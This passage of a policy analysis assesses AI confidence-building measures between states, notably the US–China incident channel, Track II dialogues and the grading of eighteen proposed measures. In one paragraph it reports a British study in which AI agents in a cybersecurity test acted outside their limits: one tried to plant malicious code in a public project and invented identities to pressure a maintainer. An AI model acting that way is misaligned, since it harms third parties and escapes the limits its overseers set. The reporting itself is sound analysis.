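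The network held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third in July 2025. To develop common methods, the third exercise tested AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). A year later the network completed its first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), which covers the choice of benchmarks and the settings that make two tests comparable.

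This comes close to what participants in the 2023 workshop wanted from shared evaluations, but the members share selectively. A Canadian contribution to the network's discussions recommends that evaluators explain their methods but withhold sensitive test data, such as material on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards. Withholding this data is sensible because publishing it could help an attacker and would let developers train their models on the test.

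National interest also limits cooperation. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (CAISI, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If a close ally's access can change within weeks, a rival could hardly depend on getting it.

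Governments also test rivals' models without an agreement. In July 2026 the American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, their joint evaluation of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

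The assessment surely reduced American uncertainty about a Chinese system, but it resembles intelligence work more than confidence-building because it didn't depend on Chinese cooperation. It also left much uncertain, since the testers ran only some of their cyber evaluations and estimated K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) still warned that Chinese models can behave differently from others in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss.

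Companies have also tested one another's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic published results from such an exchange in August 2025. In 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Both companies are American, so even a regular exchange between them would not have given Chinese testers access.

### Can a document for customers reassure a rival?

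A domestic measure can count as confidence-building if it reduces a rival state's uncertainty. To do so, it must produce information that the rival can obtain and has reason to believe, about something the rival might misread in a crisis.

System cards can reasonably be counted as CBMs. The definition that Shoker and colleagues quote allows measures to be unilateral and even non-governmental, so a card can qualify even if a company wrote it. A card may even be more believable than a diplomatic note because it is written for customers, and a company that misleads its customers risks lawsuits and lost business. Under SB 53 it also risks a fine for false statements, though $1 million is small for a company of this size.

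There is evidence that China pays attention to published test results. In August 2026 the state news agency Xinhua reported a British study of how AI agents behaved during a cybersecurity challenge. Testers ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in ten runs the agents took 19 actions clearly outside the test's limits. Zhang (2026) recounts in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who rejected the code.

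An independent report like this can make it easier for Beijing to believe a later American claim that a model malfunctioned, just as disclosing known flaws in advance would. The report would also help an attacker blame a model for a deliberate operation.

The first objection is that these cards describe the commercial version of a model, not one that a military has adapted. The British study shows how much the version matters. Its testers had switched off some safeguards and allowed internet access, and both Anthropic and OpenAI replied that these conditions did not represent ordinary use of their models. A Chinese analyst would have to guess which version an American command used.

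Shoker and colleagues distinguish CBMs from domestic AI rules, which they say govern dealings between companies and consumers. They noted in 2023 that some of their proposals were already becoming consumer protections, and that the remaining work was to persuade public and private parties of the proposals' value for international security. On that view, a mandatory card in California is a starting point for a CBM, but a government would still have to extend it to defence systems or promise a rival that it would continue to share the information.

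The objection about coverage is the stronger one. A card for a released model deserves some credit because it can correct a rival's mistaken idea of what that model can do, but it does little for a naval commander facing an autonomous vessel. It also does not bind the government whose conduct the rival is trying to predict, and the developer could publish less next year without any state breaking a commitment.

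### Two grades for each measure

The domestic grade applies the same stages to companies and national regulators. The interstate grade counts only commitments and joint practice among governments, including those from the UN, REAIM and the US–China summit.

| No. | Measure | Domestic practice | Between states | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Sharing of information about AI incidents | 3 in California | 2 for the United States and China | Little, because the reports are confidential |
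| 15 | Model and system cards | 4 | 0 | Claims about commercial models, hard to check |
| 16 | Content provenance and watermarks | 4 in China, 3 in the EU | 1 | Little about official material |
| 17 | Joint red teaming and table-top exercises | 4 | 4 within the testing network, 1 elsewhere | Published results only |
| 18 | Sharing of datasets and evaluations | 4 | 4 within the testing network, 0 elsewhere | Test methods and some scores |

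The score for California's incident law stays at 3 because the reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether developers have filed any. The same measure scores 2 between countries, only because of the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September.

The grade of 0 for system cards is severe. It would be 4, at least for commercial models, if a company's unilateral disclosure counted as a CBM, and the evidence that Chinese media follow published tests gives some support for counting it. But 0 is still the better grade for judging governments, because no state has offered system cards to a rival or promised to publish them for its military systems.

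The two 4s for the testing network have the opposite weakness. Its member governments are clearly cooperating, but they are mostly allies and partners, who need less reassurance about one another. The network's exercises have also involved testing rather than table-top crises, so they fulfil only half of number 17. A joint exercise that included China would match the original proposal much better, even if it used nothing more sensitive than a public benchmark.

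## Whether the proposals caused the commitments

The grades record what governments did, but a government can do what someone proposed for reasons unrelated to the proposal. Washington might have wanted an alert line to Beijing even if no think tank had described one. A proposal influenced a commitment if, without it, the commitment would have been made later, had different content or not been made at all. No one can observe what would have happened without the proposal, so any case for influence rests on indirect evidence.

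### Evidence of influence

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | A proposal must reach officials before they settle their plans | The plan may be much older than its announcement |
| Wording | People who borrow an idea often keep its odd details | Common phrases recur without any borrowing |
| Testimony | Officials know what they read and discussed | Proposers and their funders like to take credit, and officials like to appear original |
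| Careers | An author who enters government can argue for the idea there | The author may have learned the idea from officials in the first place |
| Other causes | A strong motive of the government's own makes the proposal less necessary | A motive may explain why a government acted but not why it chose that measure |

Unusual wording shared by a proposal and an official text is stronger evidence of influence than common wording, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a grader initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the proposal influenced the text. The text then repeats a common phrase that officials would use 90 per cent of the time if they had borrowed the idea and 70 per cent of the time if they had not. The chance of influence rises only to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.49), or about 36 per cent. Now suppose the text instead repeats an unusual detail, such as a particular deadline, that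 officials would include 50 per cent of the time if they had borrowed the idea and 2 per cent of the time if they had not. The chance rises to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.014), or about 91 per cent. Most matches between AI proposals and government texts involve common wording.

### The nuclear statement and the Track II talks

Biden and Xi's affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons has two possible sources outside government. One is the set of American proposals published in 2021. The other is a Track II dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since October 2019.

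The dialogue had held eleven rounds by January 2025, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public event with participants in the dialogue. The teams exchanged memos early on about how AI can fail, so that neither side would assume the other was ignorant of the dangers and rush its own systems. They also discussed invented crises, including one about AI and nuclear use, that Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote so that either country could have been at fault.

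According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, both teams agreed by spring 2024 that people, rather than AI systems, must control and be accountable for any final decision on nuclear use. The presidents endorsed nearly the same idea that November, so the timing is consistent with the teams' agreement having influenced them.

The wording of the Lima sentence is closer to the experts' Track II formula than to Washington's 2022 text with Britain and France. The Lima sentence and the Track II formula cover only the decision itself, while the 2022 text also covered actions that inform it. However, negotiators would have reached the same wording by cutting the part that Beijing had declined to endorse in Seoul.

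Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said they were proud that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue had found agreement, but he did not claim that the dialogue caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, went further and credited the endorsement to a glossary of AI terms that the teams had published in August 2024. His claim is hard to believe, because a funder has reason to see results and the first six terms the teams discussed concerned weapons, autonomy and human-machine interaction.

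The American team had no need to persuade Washington of the principle of keeping a human in the loop, because the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already pledged to do so. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy at the time, and he joined the dialogue after leaving government. If the talks influenced either government, it was probably Beijing, where Tsinghua's centre had good access; a former vice foreign minister chaired it when the dialogue began. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) likewise described participants in a series of unofficial US–China talks as having close government ties. Experts with such ties can also be influenced by their governments, so the Chinese experts may have agreed to the principle because they knew their government could accept it.

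The evidence that the published American proposals caused the commitments is weaker. The Biden administration carried out NSCAI's advice on launch authority in roughly the recommended order, and officials surely knew of a report that Congress had commissioned. But the Nuclear Posture Review is the obvious place for any nuclear promise, and American policy in 2020 already required a presidential decision to launch.

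Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS proposals, joined the Pentagon in 2022 to run its Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. He could have argued for the nuclear commitment there, but his arrival cannot have caused the policy, which predated both his paper and his job.

The White House also had its own reasons. A year before Lima, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said it was interested in talking to China about limiting AI in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Another expert cited in the article thought the subject ideal because even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree. This interest explains why Washington asked, but not why China accepted when it did.

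There is therefore moderate evidence that the Track II talks made the sentence easier for Beijing to accept, but only weak evidence that the published proposals changed American nuclear policy.

### The Declaration and its Pentagon ancestry

The personal links between proposers and officials are closest for the Political Declaration on military AI. When the State Department announced it in February 2023, Horowitz was running a Pentagon office whose work included policy on autonomous weapons. His co-author Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's original 2012 directive on those weapons.

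Their CNAS paper also anticipated the form the Declaration took. It suggested a written code or statement of principles, ideally supported by the major military powers, but added that a statement from "like-minded countries" would still have some value if that proved impossible. The Declaration became the second kind of statement, endorsed by 58 states but not by China or Russia.

Much of the Declaration's content was older than the CNAS paper. The Pentagon had updated its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before the announcement, and Steene and Jenks showed that two of the Declaration's measures follow older department policy. Scharre had helped write part of that policy, so the paper and the Declaration may be similar because both drew on Pentagon policy.

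Earlier outside advice did shape the Declaration. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory panel to the Pentagon, proposed a set of principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted them within months, in early 2020, and the Declaration's measure against unintended bias follows one of them. This adoption is much better evidence of influence than a resemblance between texts. But it happened before any of the five main lists appeared, so they could not have caused it.

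The Declaration's omissions are also mild evidence against the proposals' influence. Horowitz and Scharre's most distinctive ideas were markings for autonomous vehicles, areas closed to them and rules for encounters with a rival's forces. None of these became American policy through the Declaration, although one of the two was in office. The evidence is only mild because they offered their list for discussion without advocating it, and a single official cannot write a government's policy alone.

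The United States most likely turned its own rules into an international text. Proposals such as the CNAS code of conduct may have encouraged it to do so, but the public evidence for this is weak.

### The proposals of September 2026

The incident channel seems at first to be the clearest case of influence. On 17 September 2026, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported that two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue wanted a US–China hotline for AI incidents. Three days later, Bessent told reporters that Washington had offered Beijing an alert system.

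The experts were Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Brookings had published their recommendations the week before in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Jiang's hotline would connect the two militaries, so that one side could explain that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

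These recommendations almost certainly came too late to inspire the offer. Governments rarely turn a think-tank article into an offer to a rival in ten days, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold official talks on AI. Stanciuc notes that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported earlier in September that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

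The content differs too. Jiang proposed a military line, whereas Bessent, a finance official, proposed notices about incidents that affect national security. The agreed texts contain none of the proposed limits on cyberattacks or nuclear systems. AsiaOne reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the recommendations by 17 September, but that the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions.

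Earlier proposals are more likely to have caused the commitments. A Lawfare article, apparently written around 2024 because it describes a statement by AI scientists from that year as recent, recommended hotlines to contain AI incidents. In May 2026 an expert at Tsinghua's centre suggested "communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents", according to AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue*. By early September, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommended a standing dialogue modelled on the two countries' regular talks about military encounters at sea. Godek and Elmgren also knew when they wrote it that officials were about to meet.

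The closest match in wording is Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which was online by July. The Chinese version of the September agreement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, promised "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Bessent had called the idea a "notification mechanism" five days earlier, so the phrase changed during the final negotiations. Someone may have taken the new phrase from an expert paper, but it is also ordinary diplomatic English that either side could have chosen without reading one.

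Logogram's more distinctive warning is that the existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which may be far too slow for an AI incident. This warning has not appeared in an official text. The case for influence will be stronger if the two governments publish rules that require contact within hours and put AI specialists at each end.

Officials gave other reasons for the offer. Bessent spoke of "common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Washington mainly wanted to discuss "avoiding shared risks" (Al Jazeera, *What's the US–China AI 'hotline' that Trump plans to pitch to Xi*, 2026). These reasons fit what the proposals recommend, but a government alarmed by AI would give the same reasons without them.

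Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released in April, showed an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that concern rose in both capitals. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also pointed to a growing number of incidents involving advanced AI. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat, who gave a less cooperative motive for talks, saying they give Washington "visibility into where China is going". A channel could serve that purpose even if nobody in Washington cared about building confidence.

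The evidence that the proposals reported on 17 September caused the offer is very weak. It is somewhat stronger for the earlier papers, which had time to reach officials and may have supplied the idea or the phrase, but no public testimony connects them to the agreement.

### The sceptical reading and the reply

A sceptic can explain all three cases without crediting the proposals. The United States already kept humans in charge of nuclear launches and already had rules for military AI, and by 2026 both governments feared AI incidents. When experts publish dozens of ideas, some will match whatever governments do next. Governments have also neglected the ideas that would have required new behaviour, such as marking autonomous vehicles. If proposals drove policy, at least one of these ideas might have got further.

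The choice was also up to very few people. Fox Business' *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (2026) reported days before the summit that the decision was Trump's. A president who wanted a success to announce would have had reason to agree without a think tank's advice.

The counterargument is that leaders decide whether they want an agreement, but others have to work out what it could contain. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Tsinghua dialogue, said in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded in July, that people in government lack the time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies. Governments can then "choose to pick up some of it or not" and deny any connection with the result.

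Ryan Hass, another former official, called the Biden administration's single round of AI talks with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations, which suggests that preparation matters. By contrast, Trump and Xi announced new talks in May knowing they would meet again in September, which gave their officials a deadline. Officials with a deadline need a well-known, inexpensive idea such as a hotline.

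Hass's example also counts against the dialogue. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare that same 2024 meeting, so years of unofficial work did not prevent poor official preparation. Edelman's modest account is easier to accept than the claim in the podcast's Brookings summary that such dialogues "play an important role in shaping policy discussions", because Brookings is judging its own programme there.

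The sceptic is probably right about why governments acted, but it is plausible that the proposals influenced how they worded their commitments. An internal memo citing a proposal, or a negotiator who recalled using one, would be stronger evidence than further similarities between the texts, and could change either judgement.

### Why influence needs its own record

Anyone can compare a published commitment with a published proposal, but the evidence for influence is mostly in private papers and memories and may stay secret for decades. If a measure counted as adopted only when its proposer had caused it, the incident channel would not count today but might in 2050, even though the agreement had not changed.

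"Ignored" can mean that officials never considered a proposal, or that they took no action of the kind it recommended. Governments may have ignored the CNAS paper in the first sense and still adopted one of its measures. Officials can also study a proposal carefully and reject it without leaving a trace in any text.

A Chinese officer who needs to know whether an intrusion was an accident benefits from a hotline regardless of whether a think tank or the Treasury came up with the idea. But a foundation deciding whether to fund another Track II dialogue needs to know whether the last one changed anything. The count of adopted measures should therefore include commitments whatever their cause, alongside any evidence that proposals influenced them.

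## The count under strict and lenient rules

The count depends on two choices: how far governments must have gone with a measure, and which governments must have done so.

For the first choice there are three thresholds: stage 1 or more (mentioned), stage 2 or more (endorsed) and stage 4 or more (operating).

For the second choice there are three rules:

- Any government: one government or group of governments is enough.
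- Many governments: at least 40 states, about a fifth of the UN's members, must have reached the stage. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so the two nuclear measures need five of the nine.
- The United States and China together: both must have reached the stage, so the lower of their two grades counts.

The claim that "governments" ignored the proposals could refer to either of the first two rules. The third rule comes closest to the purpose of confidence-building, which is to reassure rivals, but it leaves out some rivals. For example, CNAS mentions a hotline between India and Pakistan, and an AI version of it would count only under the "any government" rule.

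### The eighteen measures

The stage column gives each measure three grades, in this order: any government, many governments, and the United States and China together. Only dealings between states count, and a separate test covers domestic laws and company practice. "Elements kept" is the number of parts of the proposal that governments accepted, and it applies only from stage 2 upwards.

| No. | Measure | Best matching commitment | Stage | Elements kept | Marks |
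|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crisis hotline | US–China incident channel | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| 2 | Regular talks | US–China AI dialogue | 4 / 4 / 4 | 3 of 4 | Refused at the UN by Russia, the United States and others; Declaration talks lapsed |
| 3 | Rules for encounters with autonomous systems | None | 0 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
| 4 | Markings that show autonomy | None | 0 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
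| 5 | Areas closed to autonomous systems | None | 0 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
| 6 | Written code or joint declaration | Political Declaration; for China, the Call to Action | 2 / 2 / 2 | 3 of 4 | Later REAIM texts refused by China and the United States; Shenzhen agreement one-sided |
| 7 | Human control over nuclear launches | Lima statement | 3 / 2 / 2 | 2 of 5 | Refused by Russia |
| 8 | No nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft | Remarks by American generals | 1 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
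| 9 | Published testing procedures | Political Declaration | 1 / 1 / 0 | n/a | None |
| 10 | International testing standards | UN resolution on civilian AI | 1 / 1 / 1 | n/a | None |
| 11 | Published methods for legal review | *Pathways to Action* | 2 / 2 / 0 | 1 of 2 | None |
| 12 | UN expert group on CBMs | None | 0 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
| 13 | International safety research | Call to Action | 1 / 1 / 1 | n/a | None |
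| 14 | Incident information | US–China incident channel | 2 / 1 / 2 | 2 of 3 | None |
| 15 | System cards | None between states | 0 / 0 / 0 | n/a | None |
| 16 | Provenance and watermarks | UN resolution on civilian AI | 1 / 1 / 1 | n/a | None |
| 17 | Red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint tests by the network of public testing bodies | 4 / 1 / 0 | 1 of 2 | None |
| 18 | Shared datasets and evaluations | The same network | 4 / 0 / 0 | 1 of 2 | None |

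Some of these grades are new. Numbers 9 and 13 get a 1 because official texts raise each idea only in general terms. The Declaration promises to release information about how states carry out its measures, and the Call to Action invites cooperation on research.

The 0 for rules of encounter (number 3) is the easiest to dispute. CNAS lists two US–China agreements, from 1998 and 2014, on encounters between the two countries' ships and aircraft. In February 2020, a serving Chinese colonel also argued publicly for confidence-building on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. But both US–China agreements predate the proposals and were not written for autonomous systems, and the colonel's article is not a government statement.

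The Declaration has three of the four elements CNAS wanted in a code: it sets out written principles, covers military AI, and is endorsed by a wide range of countries. It lacks the fourth, support from all the major military powers. The incident channel lacks the common database that Shoker and colleagues suggested for number 14. Of the eight measures that at least one government has endorsed, only the hotline kept every element, partly because its entry on the working list is so short.

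### Nine results

| Threshold | Any government | Many governments | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 or more | 13 of 18 (72%) | 11 of 18 (61%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Stage 2 or more | 8 of 18 (44%) | 4 of 18 (22%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Stage 4 or more | 3 of 18 (17%) | 1 of 18 (6%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

In seven of the nine cells, governments did not adopt most of the measures. In the two exceptions, a measure counts as adopted if an official text or speech merely mentioned the idea.

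The most sweeping version of the claim, that no government responded, fails under every rule, since even the strictest cells contain the regular talks.

If "ignored" means that no official text or speech raised the idea, governments did not ignore most of the eighteen proposals. If both the United States and China must have raised a proposal, then a narrow majority, ten of the eighteen, were ignored.

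If the claim means that governments never endorsed the idea, it holds under all three rules. The margin is narrow under the "any government" rule, where ten measures lack an endorsement and eight have one. A lenient grader could count the UN's scientific panel on AI as shared research, which would raise measure 13 to stage 4 and make the split nine to nine.

The claim that governments responded only with words holds up best at stage 4. Many governments have put one measure into operation, and so have the United States and China together, but in both cases the measure is talks, which are weak evidence that governments went beyond words. The testing network is a better counterexample, but its members are mostly allies and partners.

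The complaint that the two great powers have drawn back from cooperation is less well supported. They have jointly endorsed five measures, while many governments have endorsed four. At stage 1 the wider group of governments has the higher count, because dozens of states have endorsed summit texts that mention several measures the two powers have not taken up together.

### The same count at four dates

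The record has changed quickly, so a verdict that was fair one year can be wrong the next. The table counts the measures, including lapsed ones, that had reached stage 2 or higher by each of four dates. The December 2022 count covers only the eleven measures that CNAS and NSCAI had proposed by then, because governments could not have ignored unpublished ideas.

| Date | Measures proposed | Any government | Many governments | United States and China |
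|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11 | 1 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| December 2024 | 18 | 4 (22%) | 3 (17%) | 3 (17%) |
| December 2025 | 18 | 5 (28%) | 3 (17%) | 3 (17%), one lapsed |
| Early December 2026 | 18 | 8 (44%) | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |

The claim that the proposed measures were ignored was closest to true in December 2022, when human control over nuclear launches was the only one that had been endorsed. The count rises to two if NATO's principles for its own members qualify as a written code. But the proposals were less than two years old at the time.

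By December 2024 the count had risen because of the REAIM summits, the Declaration, the Lima statement and the first US–China talks on AI. It then barely changed for a year. The US–China talks had lapsed by December 2025, so only two of the three measures between the countries were still in force. Most of the more pessimistic assessments date from early 2026 and fit that stalled year well.

Three measures reached stage 2 in 2026: the hotline, the sharing of incident information, and the sharing of methods for legal review. Part of the rise since 2022 comes from adding later proposals to the list, some of which were easier to accept. Among the eleven original measures alone, the "any government" count rose from one in 2022 to three in 2024 and 2025, and to four (36 per cent) in 2026.

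The count can depend on the exact date. Just after Kelly and colleagues reported no formal AI agreement, the September texts came out, and one sentence in them about a channel raised the count for the two powers from three measures to five overnight.

Repeating the count would therefore be more useful than refining it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of national AI rules, similarly recommends repeating its survey after twelve months. It also notes that documents alone cannot show whether the offices named in a law receive the reports it requires, or whether anything follows when they do. A count of CBMs will face the same problem once the US–China channel has named offices.

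### How fragile the result is

With eighteen measures on the list, each accounts for about 5.6 percentage points, so a single disputed grade can look like a trend. The next table shows how many measures are at stage 2 or higher when the list or the rules are changed, one change at a time.

| Change | Measures | Any government | Many governments | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 8 (44%) | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |
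| Drop the loosest entries (2, 6 and 13) | 15 | 6 (40%) | 2 (13%) | 3 (20%) |
| Split compound entries (3 and 17) | 20 | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) | 5 (25%) |
| Remove one-sided reports | 18 | 8 (44%) | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |
| Keep only measures between states (1 to 12) | 12 | 5 (42%) | 4 (33%) | 4 (33%) |
| Count domestic laws and practice | 18 | 10 (56%) | 4 (22%) | 5 (28%) |
| Restore the six entries left off the working list | 24 | 14 (58%) | 10 (42%) | 11 (46%) |

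Talks, codes and shared research are the loosest entries, because almost any meeting, text or joint project can satisfy them. Dropping them lowers every figure a little at stage 2. At stage 4, the counts for many governments and for the two great powers both fall to zero, because regular talks are the only operating measure in each.

Splitting combined proposals into their parts makes little difference to the count. Only red teaming, and not table-top exercises, has progressed beyond being mentioned. The incidents agreement proposed by CNAS can also be split, into rules of behaviour and information-sharing about planned deployments in disputed areas, but governments have endorsed neither part.

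Removing one-sided reports doesn't change the count, because the only one in the table, the Shenzhen agreement, raised no grade. Such reports are still worth marking, because American and Chinese accounts of a summit have differed before. After the May 2026 summit, the White House reported that the two presidents had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither point, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. But Wu reported that in September both governments said Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, so a one-sided report may later prove correct.

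Domestic practice affects the count only under the "any government" rule, where system cards and content labels bring the total to ten and turn a minority of the measures into a majority. However, a rival's military would learn very little from a Californian law on system cards.

Restoring the six omitted entries changes the result most, by 14 to 19 points, if every government gets credit for them. Endorsement would then look like the norm under the "any government" rule.

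The choice of threshold affects the result more than any change to the list. Under the "any government" rule, the share falls from 72 per cent at stage 1 to 17 per cent at stage 4. Without misstating a fact, a writer could choose to report 79 per cent by counting every measure on the longer list that any government has mentioned, or zero by dropping the loose entries and counting only measures that the United States and China have in operation together.

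### Checking one grader against another

Nobody has yet graded the working list a second time, so the figures above rest on a single set of judgements. A second person could check them by working from the same list, texts and scale without seeing the first set of grades. The two could then compare results using Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement two people would reach by chance:

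κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The following figures are invented. Two graders decide whether each of the eighteen measures has reached stage 2.

| | Second grader: yes | Second grader: no |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: yes | 6 | 2 |
| First grader: no | 1 | 9 |

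They agree on 6 + 9 = 15 measures, so observed agreement is 15/18, or 0.83. The first grader answers yes 8 times in 18 and the second 7 times in 18. If they had given those answers at random, both would have said yes with probability 8/18 × 7/18 = 0.17, and both no with probability 10/18 × 11/18 = 0.34. Chance agreement is therefore 0.51, and

κ = (0.83 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.66

That is decent agreement, but clearly less impressive than 83 per cent.

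The correction matters most at stage 4, where nearly every answer is no. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each grader finds exactly one operating measure but they pick different ones. They still agree on the sixteen easier measures, or 89 per cent of the total. Chance agreement is slightly higher, at 0.895, so kappa is about −0.06. If they had picked the same measure, kappa would have been 1. Because kappa can change this much when there are so few positive cases, the graders should publish the full table as well.

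Kappa also treats the eighteen answers as separate judgements, but the answers on the hotline and incident information both depend on one channel, and those on numbers 17 and 18 depend on one network. On the full scale from 0 to 5, plain kappa would count a disagreement between 1 and 2 as heavily as one between 0 and 5, so a weighted version, which gives partial credit for near misses, suits these ordered grades better. Neither version detects a mistake that both graders make, because they still agree.

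The list of disagreements would be the most useful part of the exercise. Graders would be most likely to disagree about legal reviews, where *Pathways to Action* only invites states to share their methods, and about the US–China dialogue. One grader might put the dialogue at stage 4 because the White House used the word "established", while another might look for a meeting before doing so. If no meeting took place in November, their grades could differ.

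### Common counting errors

The easiest mistake is to count announcements as measures. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an item on a market-news site, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The Chinese readout carried by Xinhua does not mention guardrails, although it reports that the two sides agreed to map out an action plan for the overall relationship. Counting the guardrails and Bessent's military agreement as two new measures would raise the two powers' share at stage 2 from 5 of 18 to 7 of 20, or 35 per cent, even though no one had done anything. A count with this error jumps at every summit and relies on press reports that governments have "agreed to" establish, sign or plan something.

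Counting a measure once for each document that contains it produces more commitments than measures. Human control over nuclear launches, for example, is one measure that appears in six documents: the 2022 American nuclear review, a joint paper by three governments, the first version of the Declaration, the Seoul Blueprint, the Lima statement and a UN resolution. The working list also has some double counting, since the incident channel counts under both number 1 and number 14. Without number 14, the two powers have endorsed 4 of 17 measures, or 24 per cent. EconoTimes reported that the two governments were planning to exchange testing practices, which could fit number 10, 17 or 18, but the table counts this exchange only under number 10.

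A count that ignores lapses can never fall. On paper, the United States and China had the same three measures in December 2025 as a year earlier, although their talks on AI had stopped. A total that never falls from year to year may mean that the grader did not check whether old channels still work.

A yes-or-no count puts a government that voted against a measure in the same column as one that never discussed it. Of the count's errors, treating refusal as neglect matters most to whether the measures were "ignored". In the master table, only regular talks, written codes and human control over nuclear launches are marked "refused". All three are among the most widely adopted measures, because a government can publicly refuse a measure only after someone has proposed it.

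No government is on record rejecting any of the five measures at stage 0: markings for autonomous vehicles, areas closed to them, rules for their encounters, a UN expert group on CBMs and the exchange of system cards. Officials may have considered some of these in private and seen the drawbacks that CNAS itself described, but on the public record, these are the proposals that governments ignored in the ordinary sense of the word.
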